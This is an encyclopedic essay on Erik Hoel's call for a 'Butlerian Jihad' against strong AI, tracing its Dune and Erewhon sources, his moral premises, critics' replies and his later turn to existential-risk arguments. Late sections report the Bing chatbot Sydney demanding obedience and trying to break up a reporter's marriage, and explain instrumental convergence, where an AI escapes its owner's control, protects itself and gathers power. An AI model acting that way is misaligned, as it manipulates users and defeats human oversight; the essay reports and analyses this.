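# Erik Hoel's "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI": the argument for a taboo and the replies to it

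## The essay, its author and the Dune story behind its title

The American neuroscientist and novelist Erik Hoel published the essay "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI" on June 30, 2021 in his Substack newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel argues that people should stop trying to build strong AI, meaning artificial intelligence with general, humanlike abilities and possibly a conscious mind. The subtitle is "a proposal to ban AI research by treating it like human-animal hybrids". The title comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), in which an ancient revolt destroyed the thinking machines and led to a religious ban on making more.

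The subtitle is broader than the proposal, because Hoel did not want to stop all work on AI. The science fiction writer Jetse de Vries (2021) quotes Hoel's proposed rule in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*. A company setting out to make an AI would have to show that the system cannot pass certain general tests, that "it is specialised in some fundamental way", and that it is not conscious in the way humans are. A program that only drives a car would meet that standard. De Vries still counted self-driving cars among the things we would lose under a ban. He reasoned that nobody can yet test a system for consciousness, so only a halt to all AI research would be sure to work.

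Hoel studies consciousness, in the sense of having experience, however much or little a creature can do. He took his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison under Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist and psychiatrist who proposed integrated information theory in 2004. The theory ties consciousness to the way the parts of a system act on one another, and measures how much the whole does beyond what the parts would do separately. On this view, two machines could give the same answers to every question while only one had any experience. Hoel worked on the mathematics of the theory with Tononi, and early in 2021 he published a paper with Johannes Kleiner on how theories of consciousness might be falsified. Readers who commented on the essay quoted Hoel as writing that "we currently lack a scientific theory of consciousness".

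Hoel also writes fiction, which makes it less surprising that he took a moral rule from a novel. His own first novel, *The Revelations*, came out the same year and is about a murder among young consciousness researchers. One commenter was wary of taking moral systems from science fiction and cited L. Ron Hubbard, who wrote in the genre and founded Scientology.

### The Butlerian Jihad in *Dune*

Herbert wrote very little about the Jihad. The first novel has a few lines of dialogue on it and a glossary entry, which Ray Blank reproduces in *The 19th Century Satire That Anticipated The Threat Of AI*. The entry describes "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" and dates it from 201 to 108 B.G., before the founding of the Spacing Guild, which later controls all travel between the stars. It also gives the revolt's chief commandment, which survives in the empire's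 scripture, the Orange Catholic Bible: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The story of *Dune* takes place more than ten thousand years later, and the rule still holds. Anyone who makes or owns a thinking machine faces death, and people do without even pocket calculators.

An early scene, quoted on the book-review site Goodreads, explains the revolt. A Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, a secretive order of highly trained women, is questioning the hero, Paul Atreides. She tells him that men once turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but "that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Paul answers with the commandment against making a machine in the likeness of a mind. She replies that the scripture should have forbidden a machine made "to counterfeit a human mind". Herbert does not dwell on the change of wording,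 but it bears on a recurring problem in the debate over Hoel's essay. A counterfeit mind could fool everyone without having any experience, whereas a likeness might be close enough to a real mind to have some.

With the computers gone, people had to do the computers' work. "The Great Revolt took away a crutch," the Reverend Mother says, and schools grew up to train human talents in its place. DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert’s Dune*, identifies three of them:

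- The mentats are human computers. They memorise vast amounts of data and work out probabilities from what has happened before.
- The navigators of the Spacing Guild combine higher mathematics with melange, a drug that gives them enough foresight to pick a safe course between stars.
- The Bene Gesserit train perception and control of the body, and apply both to politics and to a breeding programme that has run for thousands of years.

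Tim O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert*, a study of the novelist, treats these schools as the real point of the Jihad. O'Reilly writes that people in our culture believe the thermometer over their own discomfort, while the trained humans of *Dune* have learned to trust the discomfort.

Herbert did not present the result as a happy one, however. In DiTommaso's reading, the Jihad brought technology to a halt and promoted religion over science. Closed groups held the remaining technical knowledge, with advanced mathematics, for example, largely confined to the Guild. This helped to sustain a rigid feudal order in which almost nobody could change rank or even leave their planet. Hoel took the commandment from this world, but his proposal does not require the rest of it.

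### Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*

Herbert's glossary does not explain the word "Butlerian". Blank takes it as an allusion to the English novelist Samuel Butler. The scholarly article *A Butlerian Hauntology* proposes the same origin and also examines how Herbert conflates "jihad" and "crusade". The link is an inference, and some readers of Herbert reject it. It is also easy to miss. Holbo (2018) wrote a blog post about Butler's conscious machines, *Panpsychism, Erewhon Edition*, and made the connection with *Dune* only after a commenter pointed it out.

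Butler first raised the idea in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He developed it in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator crosses a mountain range and finds a prosperous people who react to his watch with fear and anger. Their ancestors destroyed nearly all their advanced machinery after reading a treatise by a learned professor. Three chapters of the novel give extracts from the treatise under the name "The Book of the Machines".

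The professor begins the treatise by arguing that a new kind of consciousness could still arise. The earth was once a hot ball with a cooling crust, and anyone who saw it then would have denied that conscious creatures could ever come of it, yet they did. The professor is not reassured that present machines show little sign of consciousness, since a mollusc does not have much either. The pace of change is the greater worry. If conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, then machines have made their great advances in the last moments of that time, and they are still changing far faster than any animal.

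The professor answers the objection that machines cannot breed by pointing out that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People may do for machines what the bee does for clover, and machines already help to make other machines. Others object that humans will stay in charge because they will scrap any machine that fails to serve them. He replies that people depend on machines too much for that, and would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool they own and the knowledge of how to make new ones. He expects the change of masters to be too gradual to provoke a fight. Most people, he says, will accept any arrangement that brings them "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate", even if they end up as well-treated domestic animals. He fears no existing machine, but he wants to stop the development of machines while people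 still can.

The Erewhonians took the advice. They destroyed all machinery that had been in use for less than 271 years, a figure they reached by a series of compromises, and made further invention a crime. A civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" followed and reportedly halved the population. The anti-machinists won, using every advanced weapon they could find and inventing several more. They then burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. By the time the narrator arrives, the passion has long since cooled, and scholars study the broken machines in museums with no thought of using them again.

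Butler was not recommending any of this, whereas Hoel meant his ban as a serious proposal. Blank reads the Erewhonians' remedy as a joke at the expense of Victorians who could not accept evolution, although he thinks Butler stumbled on a real moral problem. Some early reviewers thought the joke was on Darwin, but Butler denied it in the preface to the second edition, which Holbo quotes, and professed "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory.

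### Which revolt?

Many people who know the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" picture a war against robots. That version comes from the prequels that Frank Herbert's son Brian wrote with Kevin J. Anderson, beginning with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* in 2002, sixteen years after Frank's death. An extract on the bookseller Powell's site describes the story as one of "free humans rebelling against the domination of robots, computers, and cymeks". In these books, a group of ambitious humans uses everyone's reliance on machines to seize power, then gives an AI called Omnius so much control that it overthrows them. The machines then enslave most of humanity for centuries before the revolt begins.

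In Frank Herbert's own version, humanity feared the people who designed and controlled the AI more than it feared the AI, according to Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI*. The Reverend Mother's speech supports this, and so does a later novel, *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), in which the revolt begins among people repelled by how much machines had come to guide their lives. O'Reilly found more evidence in a 1968 article Herbert wrote for the San Francisco Examiner. In it, Herbert imagined the history books of 2068 describing a bloody revolt at the turn of the century, after the majority had used computer records to persecute people with unpopular views. The rebels destroyed most of the computers and erased the data.

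Commenters on Hoel's essay raised this difference. One said that people in *Dune* adopted their rule only after a long war against AIs, and expected the real world to wait for proof of danger too. Another objected that the war against evil robots appears only in the novels by Herbert's son, and that both Frank Herbert and Butler were thinking of something closer to the way people use computers today. A third defended the son's novels, saying they drew on his father's notes. The second commenter seems right about Frank Herbert, though his glossary does list conscious robots among the revolt's targets. The objection is only half right about Butler, whose professor worries about dependence but starts from the prospect that machines will become conscious.

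Herbert's characters object to relying on machines and to the power this gives the machines' owners, and specialised software can cause both problems. Hoel objects to the artificial mind itself, which he calls an abomination. His proposal therefore fits the wording of the commandment, with its "likeness of a human mind", much better than it fits the grievance behind the revolt. In November 2021 a reader challenged him on this, writing that AI would probably overtake human abilities one at a time, wherever that was profitable, and could do great damage to human community long before anyone built strong AI. Hoel agreed that people were perhaps too focused on strong AI, and said he expected a backlash against the gradual kind too, possibly in the form of legislation.

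### Strong and weak AI

Hoel uses "weak AI" for AI built for a particular task, such as driving a car, and "strong AI" for AI that has the general range of a human mind and may be conscious. When a commenter accused him of wanting to ban what was mostly "fancy statistical regression", Hoel replied that he had distinguished the two, and pointed to an IBM page explaining them. He thought weak AI would spread through daily life and did not expect anyone to hold it back. From 2022 on, his target was much the same, but he mostly called it artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

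The definition of strong AI combines intelligence, which concerns what a system can do, with consciousness, which concerns whether it experiences anything. A machine might reason well about every subject and feel nothing, or have some dim experience and be good at very little. One of the essay's first admirers told Hoel that he should have paid more attention to this distinction, because as far as anyone knows neither property requires the other. Hoel conceded that consciousness was the unpredictable factor, but he thought one could make a strong moral case against general intelligence whether or not it was conscious. He also thought a conscious AI was very unlikely to have the mind of an affectionate mammal. The rule that de Vries quotes covers both properties, since a company would have to show that its system is neither general nor conscious in the human way.

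### AI in mid-2021

When Hoel wrote, the most impressive general system was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. It had learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and could produce essays, answers and dialogue on almost any subject without separate training for each. It was also unreliable, and most people had never used it, since ChatGPT would not be released for another seventeen months. Hoel judged that the best systems, including GPT-3, were "not in the Strong category yet, although they may be getting close". When a commenter quoted that sentence to him, his reply was a little more guarded. He said that nearly all existing AI was weak, and that GPT-3 definitely was not strong but was at least moving towards generality.

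Fluent text could already unsettle people who knew what had produced it. The essay *What kind of new language could the insect teach us?*, which discusses GPT-3's writing, describes a passage that suddenly breaks into an angry rant about who owns words. The shift in voice gave the essayist a hunch that "some sort of 'person'" was behind it, and reminded them of Garry Kasparov's bewilderment at a move by the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Such a reaction is poor evidence of a mind, as the comparison suggests, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

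The range of such models has kept widening since Hoel wrote the essay. In 2024, Blank observed that generative AI was causing safety concerns because its outputs were becoming more general.

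## The moral case for banning strong AI

Danger was not Hoel's main reason for wanting a ban. He wanted a taboo, a shared sense that building strong AI is wrong in itself, which would hold without anyone having to weigh the costs and benefits of each new system. The subtitle and the passages that readers of The Intrinsic Perspective quoted back to him yield an argument with five premises:

1. Forecasts of benefit and doom offset each other. Hoel thought there was "just as much an argument" for a utopia of great hospitals and endless leisure as for a world in which robots hunt people to death, so expected consequences cannot justify a ban.
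2. Anyone trying to build strong AI would create failed or suffering minds on the way to a successful one.
3. Strong AI is "immoral in and of itself", for example because people would have little to do with it except keep "robotic slaves".
4. It is an abomination, because people made it and it is "not an evolved being".
5. Societies already reject human-animal hybrids on such grounds, so they could reject strong AI too.

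Premise 1 sets aside the usual debate over consequences but gives no reason for a ban. Premises 2 to 4 are meant to establish that strong AI is wrong, and premise 5 to show that people can act on such a judgement. Hoel did not give the premises equal weight, and called the wrongness of strong AI itself "far more important than the process" of building it.

### Weighing utopia against doom

Part of the appeal of premise 1 was practical. One reader, who had never imagined taking a moral stance instead of a utilitarian one, thought society might find the moral stance easier to support. The same reader said that believing in a machine powerful enough to end the world almost requires technological optimism, so people who lack that optimism never consider the danger.

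However, the premise is shaky as a claim about expected value. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and having an argument for each outcome does not establish those probabilities. If the chance of utopia were 90% and the chance of disaster 10%, the two would cancel only if the disaster were exactly nine times as bad as the utopia was good. It is more charitable to read Hoel as saying that nobody knows the numbers well enough to base a law on them.

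Another reader argued that consequences could still support a halt, because the benefits of AI will be available in a hundred or a thousand years. On this view, people could pause for a few centuries, study the risks and lose very little. If the utopia in the example above scores 1 and the disaster −9, going ahead now has an expected value of zero. If a long pause cut the chance of disaster to 5%, the expected value would rise to 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. Waiting would then be worthwhile unless the generations who went without AI lost more than half the value of the utopia. This is a good argument for a pause, but it cannot justify a taboo, since the pause would end once the risk was low enough.

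A third reader doubted that the utopia would be a good outcome, and compared it to the life of a grandfather who can no longer drive and would be happier driving himself, even though his grandchildren take him wherever he wants to go. Hoel seems to have shared the doubt. When someone wrote that AI would be "a final departure from the human into an abominable world" even if it did what people wanted, he replied that this was "pretty much exactly how I feel". If so, he did not really think the good and bad forecasts cancelled, because he thought humanity would lose something essential either way.

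### Failed minds and saved lives

Premise 2 assumes that the first attempts at creating a mind will go wrong, and that some of the failures may be able to suffer. One of Hoel's readers pointed out that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger had tried hard to bring machine suffering to public attention, which Hoel had not known. The reader had written fiction about a conscious AI with several kinds of angst, and admitted to having forgotten the failed versions that must have come before it.

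Beckers, in *AAAI*, describes a common form of the worry, which is that the possibility of humanity causing an AI extreme suffering is important enough to take seriously even if it is very unlikely. Beckers thinks this idea, like the matching one about AI causing extreme human suffering, relies on problematic philosophical assumptions. The idea also fits poorly with Hoel's argument, because it multiplies a small probability by an enormous harm, and premise 1 was supposed to do away with that kind of reasoning. Premise 2 fits the rest of the essay better as a claim about responsibility, that nobody should risk creating a creature in torment just to find out whether a design works.

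That version also answers the objection of a reader who doubted that making synthetic beings would cause more harm than evolution inflicted on trillions of our ancestors. The reader may well be right, but nobody chose the suffering that evolution caused, and a laboratory could not excuse its own cruelty by pointing to greater suffering in nature.

De Vries accepts that people should not create abominations. But in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*, published within weeks of Hoel's essay, he argues that AI can do so much good that people should consider whether that good might justify a number of abominations. His title refers to a Ray Bradbury story in which a time traveller crushes a butterfly and returns to a changed present. De Vries likens the abominations to the butterfly, because stamping them out may also destroy a future in which healthy conscious AIs live peacefully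 alongside people.

The only numbers in his argument concern self-driving cars. He took a Wikipedia figure of 1,350,000 road deaths worldwide in 2016 and supposed that self-driving cars would prevent a tenth of them, or 135,000 a year. He calls this very conservative, but the tenth is an assumption. Self-driving cars would prevent that many if, for example, they took over the driving that now leads to a fifth of road deaths and halved the death rate on it (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). On his figures, a decade without them would mean 1.35 million preventable deaths, a large number to weigh against some failed minds.

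Hoel's ban would still let AI save those lives, though, because it exempts weak AI and driving is a specialised task. The figure counts against him only if a ban on strong AI would also stop specialised AI, as De Vries believes, or if safe driving requires general intelligence. De Vries does not argue that it does. He expects AI to drive better than people because it is never inattentive or distracted, which could also be true of a narrow system.

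De Vries takes a better example from Ryota Kanai's 2017 article "We Need Conscious Robots". Kanai noted that people often cannot tell how a neural network reached a decision, and proposed giving AI systems metacognition, the ability to report their own internal states. De Vries regards this as one of the main functions of consciousness, so he concludes that AI may have to be conscious to be accountable. If he is right, Hoel's ban would rule out something valuable that weak AI cannot provide. His conclusion is doubtful, however, because a program might report its internal states accurately without experiencing any of them.

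De Vries also compares AI research with having children. Healthy parents know that a pregnancy may end in miscarriage or in a child with a fatal illness, and nobody concludes that humans should stop reproducing. He counts neurodivergent children among the bad outcomes, which many people would dispute. But parents can usually expect the child to have a life worth living, so the child, who bears the risk, also stands to gain. De Vries calls the first generation of strong AI "monsters and misfits" and asks whether they would be a worthy sacrifice for the happiness of later ones, though few parents would think of a first child that way.

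### Do we owe future minds their existence?

The later, happier AIs are central to De Vries's case. A ban would prevent perhaps billions of them from existing, and he thinks people have obligations to future generations of AIs as well as of humans. One of Hoel's readers raised the same idea more tentatively, suggesting that if we have obligations to animals and to people not yet born, we may also have an obligation to bring artificial minds into existence. This does not quite follow, since a duty to treat animals well does not imply a duty to breed more of them.

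Hoel countered that artificial minds might be "closer to insectoid than mammalian", and asked how much anyone would owe a synthetic hive mind that cared nothing for its own members. He was not sure that sentience, the capacity to feel, was good in itself. The friendly response was that people need only carefully consider the well-being of non-human minds when they make decisions.

The insect comparison weakens the supposed duty to create such minds, but it also weakens Hoel's premises 2 and 3. If people would owe little to an insect-like mind, then making a few of them badly, or putting them to work, would be a lesser wrong. Hoel can keep both premises at full strength only if he allows that some artificial minds might be enough like ours to deserve real concern. Otherwise his case depends mostly on premise 4, which does not require that the machine be harmed.

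### Slavery and consciousness

One reader asked why robotic slaves would be immoral when "they are machines, not humans", and suspected Hoel of "crypto-christianity". The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza give a reason to reject this dismissal in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that only psychological and social properties bear directly on how much moral consideration a being deserves. Being a machine is neither, so they conclude that some possible AIs would deserve about as much consideration as a human does. They also argue that people would probably owe such AIs more than they owe human strangers, because creating them would bring special duties like those parents have to their children.

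If strong AI is conscious and cares about what happens to it, forcing it to work would be seriously wrong. That doesn't show that building it is wrong in itself, because its makers could set it free. Peter Mawhorter (2025), in *The Hypocrisy of "AI Alignment" Talk*, promises to welcome AI "comrades" but no overlords, servants or slaves, and to help any that arrive in those roles to become comrades. Hoel can fairly reply by asking what else anyone would do with a strong AI. Companies spend money on AI because they want work out of it, and few would pay for a mind that was free to leave. Even the meaningful lives that De Vries imagines for future AIs are jobs that people would like someone to do: clearing plastic from the oceans as a robot, exploring the solar system as a probe and crewing a starship. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger as a prediction about how owners would behave than as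 a claim about the nature of strong AI.

If strong AI is not conscious, premise 3 mostly fails, and Hoel's own later writing supports this. In *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future* (2022), he wrote that people owe "no moral consideration" to an AI with no experience, however intelligent it seems. If people owe it nothing, they cannot enslave it. Schwitzgebel and Garza explain that a broadly utilitarian view ties moral status to pleasure and pain, while a broadly Kantian one ties it to rational capacities, which a machine might have without feeling anything. One could defend premise 3 on the Kantian view, but Hoel does not. One could also worry about what giving orders to a humanlike servant does to the person who gives them, but then the wrong would lie in the owner's character, and the machine would not literally be a slave.

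Hoel still called unconscious AIs abominations, arguing that they would replace conscious life with something that has no consciousness. Premise 4 therefore covers cases that premise 3 cannot, although in 2022 he no longer defended it by saying that the machine did not evolve.

### Abomination and repugnance

Critics attacked the original reason from opposite directions. A Christian reader objected that evolution works through time, matter and unguided chance, none of which is moral, so having evolved cannot make a creature good. This reader thought Hoel had borrowed a sense of purpose from the belief that God made humans in his image. The reader who complained of crypto-Christianity also thought Hoel had borrowed from religion, but wanted him to give up what he had borrowed. Both had found a real gap in his argument, because people don't think smallpox is good for having evolved, or penicillin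 treatment worse for not having evolved.

Another reader said that people had used this kind of human exceptionalism, the belief that humans have a special moral standing, to justify bans on embryonic stem-cell research and the abuse of animals. Someone else asked whether the stem-cell bans were supposed to be a bad thing, and called putting one's own species first "the sane and logical position". Another commenter, who did not appeal to exceptionalism, argued that humans are just another species on a rock in space, but have as much reason to fear a superior rival as the Neanderthals had to fear *Homo sapiens*. That may be a sound reason to oppose strong AI, but it rests on self-interest and would not make the machine an abomination.

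Perhaps "abomination" expresses a reaction that people can trust without being able to justify it. The bioethicist Leon Kass defended such reactions in a 1997 article against human cloning, published in a longer version as *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998). In the central passage, quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2009), Kass calls repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can fully explain the horror of incest between consenting adults or of eating human flesh, and whether failing to do so would make the horror suspect. He also grants, as Commonweal notes, that repugnance by itself is "not an argument". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses Kass in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) as one of the defenders of disgust in law. According to Metapsychology, she thinks disgust should never be a criterion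 for making something a crime. She told an interviewer in Reason's *Discussing Disgust* that an angry person can give reasons that might lead others to share the anger, whereas a person who finds gay men disgusting has no such reasons to offer. People also project disgust onto whole groups to feel pure themselves, and First Things' *Two kinds of disgust* includes a passage on her idea that such disgust rarely tracks real danger and "engineers subordination".

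Hoel's case is harder to make than those Kass chose. Nearly everyone is already horrified by cannibalism, but many people are excited by the prospect of a thinking machine, so Hoel has to create that horror before he can appeal to it. Nussbaum's warning also has some force, because if an artificial mind could suffer, a public that had learned to see it as an abomination would struggle to notice.

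### What the law on human-animal hybrids forbids

Hoel's fifth premise depends on people actually rejecting hybrids, and to some extent they do. Macintosh (2015), in *Chimeras, Hybrids, and Cybrids*, reports that in 2004 the US President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass headed, asked Congress to ban fertilising a human egg with animal sperm, or an animal egg with human sperm, and to ban placing a human embryo in an animal's womb. The Council did not object to mixing human and animal tissue in general, and accepted animal organs for human patients and human stem cells in laboratory animals. Senator Sam Brownback introduced similar bills with several further prohibitions in 2005, 2007 and 2009. None reached a vote, but Louisiana and Arizona copied them.

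The Arizona Legislature's *Production of human embryo or human-animal hybrid* makes it a class 1 misdemeanour to knowingly create a hybrid or try to. In Louisiana the penalty is up to ten years' imprisonment at hard labour, according to FindLaw. Arizona's ban has no licensing scheme, but the state allows research on animals that carry human genes, and transplants of human tissue into animals other than embryos, as long as the result is not a hybrid. The Arizona Legislature's *36-2311. Definitions* counts as hybrids various embryos that mix human and animal material, and any animal engineered to have a human brain or one made mostly of human nerve tissue. The same part of the code defines "destructive human embryonic stem cell research", which gives some support to the reader who linked Hoel's reasoning to the fight over stem cells.

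Britain licenses much of what Arizona forbids. In a section added to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* and in force since October 2009, Parliament set rules for "human admixed embryos". These include embryos from a human egg and animal sperm, human embryos with added animal cells or DNA, and "cybrids", which are mostly human but have the mitochondria of an animal egg. Scientists may create, keep and use such embryos with a licence. They must stop after 14 days, or earlier if the primitive streak appears, a sign that the cells are starting to separate into the types that will form different tissues. Nobody may place one in a woman, and no licence can allow anyone to place one in an animal.

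Applied to AI, the British rules would support a ban on strong AI, with licences only for research that stops short of it. An embryo at 14 days has no nervous system, so the licence covers material that cannot yet have a mind, and the absolute prohibitions prevent anyone from growing it into a creature that could. Hoel's proposed rule, which would let companies build only specialised systems, is similar. Such a limit would be harder to set for AI, because developers have no equivalent of the day count or the primitive streak that embryologists can use.

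There is less evidence that a taboo on hybrids can hold under pressure. Macintosh points out that researchers had no use for some of the forbidden procedures, such as putting animal embryos into women, and that an embryo combining cells from distant species would probably not survive to birth. A rule is easy to keep when few people want to break it, but many people want strong AI.

Some of the reasons for rejecting hybrids do not carry over to machines either. The New Atlantis' *Just Say No to Human–Monkey Chimeras* appeals to the respect people owe to the human body, even to a part of one, and a computer contains no human body parts. Macintosh is sceptical of the revulsion at hybrids, and attributes it to psychological essentialism, the habit of assuming that a hidden essence makes each kind of creature what it is. Her 2015 example was a mouse whose brain cells all came from human stem cells,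 as a Stanford scientist had once proposed. People shudder because they imagine that the mouse has a human intelligence, although its brain is far too small for one. Rejecting AI because it is "not an evolved being" looks open to the same criticism, since it means condemning a mind for its origin without considering what the mind is like.

The Council's own reason for opposing hybrid embryos applies much better to AI. It did not want anyone to have to judge "the humanity or moral worth" of a creature such as a "humanzee", half human and half chimpanzee. Schwitzgebel and Garza use different reasoning to reach a similar rule for machines, that people should avoid designing AIs whose moral status is unclear. Hoel could use this argument without settling whether strong AI would be conscious, because the objection is to the uncertainty itself. But he wanted a lasting taboo, and if scientists found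 a reliable test for consciousness, the objection would no longer apply to any machine whose status the test made clear.

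## How Hoel restated the call after 2021, and how people answered

When Hoel returned to the subject in 2022, he still called machine minds abominations, but for a new reason. In his essay on preventing an "inhuman future", he disagreed with longtermists, who give moral weight to the lives of future generations. He shared their concern but thought they had missed the most obvious goal, keeping humanity human. He wanted that goal to rank alongside reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or that its future is permanently ruined.

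Hoel calls this principle an axiom, but he tries to make it attractive. The characters in *Brave New World* are happy on their drugs, yet readers recognise a dystopia because nobody in it lives a human life. The plaster casts of the dead at Pompeii, some still holding hands, move visitors because the victims were so like us. He also argues that human ethics stops applying once minds become too strange, since it is unclear what murder would mean to a digital being that can copy itself without limit. This last argument conflicts with his repeated description of an inhuman civilisation as a horror, because that description judges it by human standards. The argument does support caution about a change that people could neither evaluate beforehand nor undo.

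Hoel admits that "human" is a subjective word, so he offers the "Shakespeare Test". It asks whether a future civilisation still shows the things Shakespeare wrote about, and whether its members could still appreciate the plays. He applies it to four futures:

- In the Nietzschean future, rich parents edit their children's genes for selfish advantages, and the children despise everyone else.
- In Turing's future, intelligent machines with no experience are everywhere.
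- In the future of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who imagined humanity forming a global brain, linked minds merge and individuals disappear.
- In Shakespeare's future, people go on much as before, racism and wars included.

Hoel chooses the fourth, and leaves room in it for space colonies and much longer lives.

Hoel's test is a weaker argument against AI than he suggests. Turing's future fails it because an unconscious machine can praise Shakespeare without appreciating the plays. But a society of people who loved the theatre and used unconscious machines would pass, so the objection to AI has to come from his view of consciousness.

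### The Chinese Room

That view draws on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room full of rule books. People outside pass in slips of paper written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, writes down the characters the rules prescribe and passes the slips back. The people outside are having a conversation in Chinese, but the man understands none of it, and nothing else in the room seems to either.

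Hoel takes the Chinese Room to show that a system can behave intelligently without being conscious. He notes that fewer than 18% of the philosophers in a 2020 survey thought the room understood Chinese. He adds that, under integrated information theory, the same could be true of a computer that simulates a brain. On this view, an AI or even an uploaded brain might lack consciousness however clever it seemed. Hoel disagreed on these grounds with the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, who thought it plausible that digital beings could matter at least about as much as humans.

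The argument establishes only that AIs can be Chinese Rooms. In a footnote, which the online magazine Berfrois reprinted with the essay, Hoel says that they perhaps will be but need not be. The survey result doesn't show how many real machines would resemble the room. A philosopher could deny that Searle's rule books understand anything and still expect some other computer to be conscious.

A machine's lack of consciousness doesn't by itself make it an abomination. Hoel says such machines "extinguish the light of consciousness", but a machine does that only if it takes the place of conscious beings. A chatbot that answers questions while billions of people go on living does not. Hoel's 2021 argument located the wrong in the artificial mind itself, whereas this version depends on a forecast about what the machines would displace.

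### Bing and the call for panic

In February 2023 Microsoft released a new chatbot for its search engine Bing, which soon made headlines. The chatbot, also known as Sydney, told one user to obey it because it was their master, and tried at length to break up a New York Times reporter's marriage. Hoel responded with *I am Bing, and I am evil*, suggesting that readers think about "joining the Butlerian Jihad". He was alarmed that Microsoft had released Sydney despite its behavior, and that nothing would stop companies from doing the same with more capable systems, though he didn't believe Sydney itself could threaten the world.

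Hoel now argued mainly from the fate of our species' past rivals. Nine human species lived on Earth 300,000 years ago, and only ours survives. Hoel thinks our ancestors probably killed the others, though he allows that they may just have been better hunters. If a small advantage was enough to displace close relatives, he sees no reason to expect kindness from machines that share none of our DNA. He compares AI companies to Neanderthals who welcome *Homo sapiens* into their camp because they expect better hunting.

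The comparison has a gap, because early humans competed for the same land and food, and a machine need not want either. Hoel filled it about a week later in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, a collection of replies to objections. Suppose a very intelligent AI aims to make as many paperclips as possible. Its owner could replace that goal with a new instruction, so the AI has a reason to escape the owner's control. It also has reasons to protect itself and gather power, since both would help it make paperclips. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. It gives a machine a motive for conflict with people even if it doesn't hate them, although how strongly a real system would act on that motive depends on how its makers train it.

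Instead of a taboo, Hoel now wanted the public and the government to decide whether humanity gets competitors, "after a lot of debate, and with a hefty roll of red tape". He wanted panic to start that debate. He argued that someone worried about the climate in 1970 should have turned to activism rather than wait for a complete plan or give up for lack of one, and that people worried about AI should now copy the climate movement's lobbying and outrage. He signed a petition to unplug Bing and told readers to throw soup on OpenAI's doors, copying the activists who had thrown it at a van Gogh painting, though he admitted he had hated seeing that protest.

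Hoel soon claimed a success. Within days of the Sydney stories, OpenAI published a statement that he took as a sign of renewed interest in safety, and he was sure the timing was no coincidence. He may have been right about the timing, but a company can publish a statement without changing much else. Panic is also a poor basis for the taboo he originally wanted, because a campaign that relies on fear has to keep finding new things to fear, while the taboos on incest and cannibalism hold even when nobody is frightened.

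### From taboo to risk

In 2021 Hoel set aside arguments about danger, reasoning that forecasts of utopia and doom offset each other, but two years later he was relying on such arguments. He accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of making the same kind of expected-value bet as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, except that everyone would die if Altman lost. In April 2023 he appeared on Russ Roberts's podcast. The programme's summary, *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI*, presented his case as one about existential risk from unreliable and uncontrollable systems in the hands of profit-seeking companies.

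Part of the explanation is that he had changed his mind about the technology. In 2017 he had argued that general intelligence would be very hard to build. He drew on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single neural network can be the best at every task, and expected narrow systems to improve faster than general ones. By 2023 he thought that models trained to predict text showed he had been wrong. He also rejected the claim that they were "just autocomplete". He pointed out that some neuroscientists think the brain's overall function is to minimise surprise, and that nobody would conclude from this that humans are harmless.

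Faster progress cannot settle the matter alone, since it brings the hoped-for hospitals closer as well as the killer robots. The larger change was in the burden of proof. In the second essay, Hoel says the only acceptable argument against worrying is an unshakeable certainty that machines are nowhere near surpassing us. It is reasonable to ask more of the people taking a risk when one possible outcome is extinction. But anyone who adopts this position and later becomes convinced that AGI is safe has no reason left to oppose it, whereas the 2021 essay gave a reason that would still apply if AGI were safe.

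He had not entirely dropped the older argument. He compared living beside superior intelligences to the life of wild animals near humans, who may build a car park over the animals' home for reasons the animals can never know. He did not want people to live with that anxiety and lack of control, whether or not a catastrophe came. One reader of the collection thought the whole subject rested on a moral judgement of this kind, that human consciousness is special and worth protecting.

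Hoel also began to write about a more ordinary harm, pollution by AI-generated content. A science fiction magazine had stopped taking submissions because people were flooding it with mediocre AI stories, and he likened the magazine to a river downstream of a factory. In March 2024 he wrote in The New York Times about AI-generated content. This pollution comes from systems that already exist, so it fits a reader's 2021 warning to him about gradual damage.

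### "Luddite" and "terrorist"

Critics called people like Hoel Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. He replied that AI can't be judged by technologies such as electricity, which have neither intelligence nor goals. Factory machines that were stronger or more dexterous than workers did not threaten humanity's position, he argued, because humans had not taken over the world by strength or dexterity. They had done it by intelligence, and a more intelligent machine would compete with them at that.

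This is a good answer to the charge of technophobia, and the 2022 essay supports it, since he welcomes space travel and longer lives there. The answer works only for systems that really pursue goals, and one reader doubted that Sydney did. The reader argued that a model trained on human conversations will produce drama because they are full of it, with no intention behind the threats. Hoel's general reply was that "if it acts like an agent, it is an agent". That was debatable for a chatbot that lost track of the conversation within a few exchanges, but it is harder to dispute for later models that work through long programming tasks.

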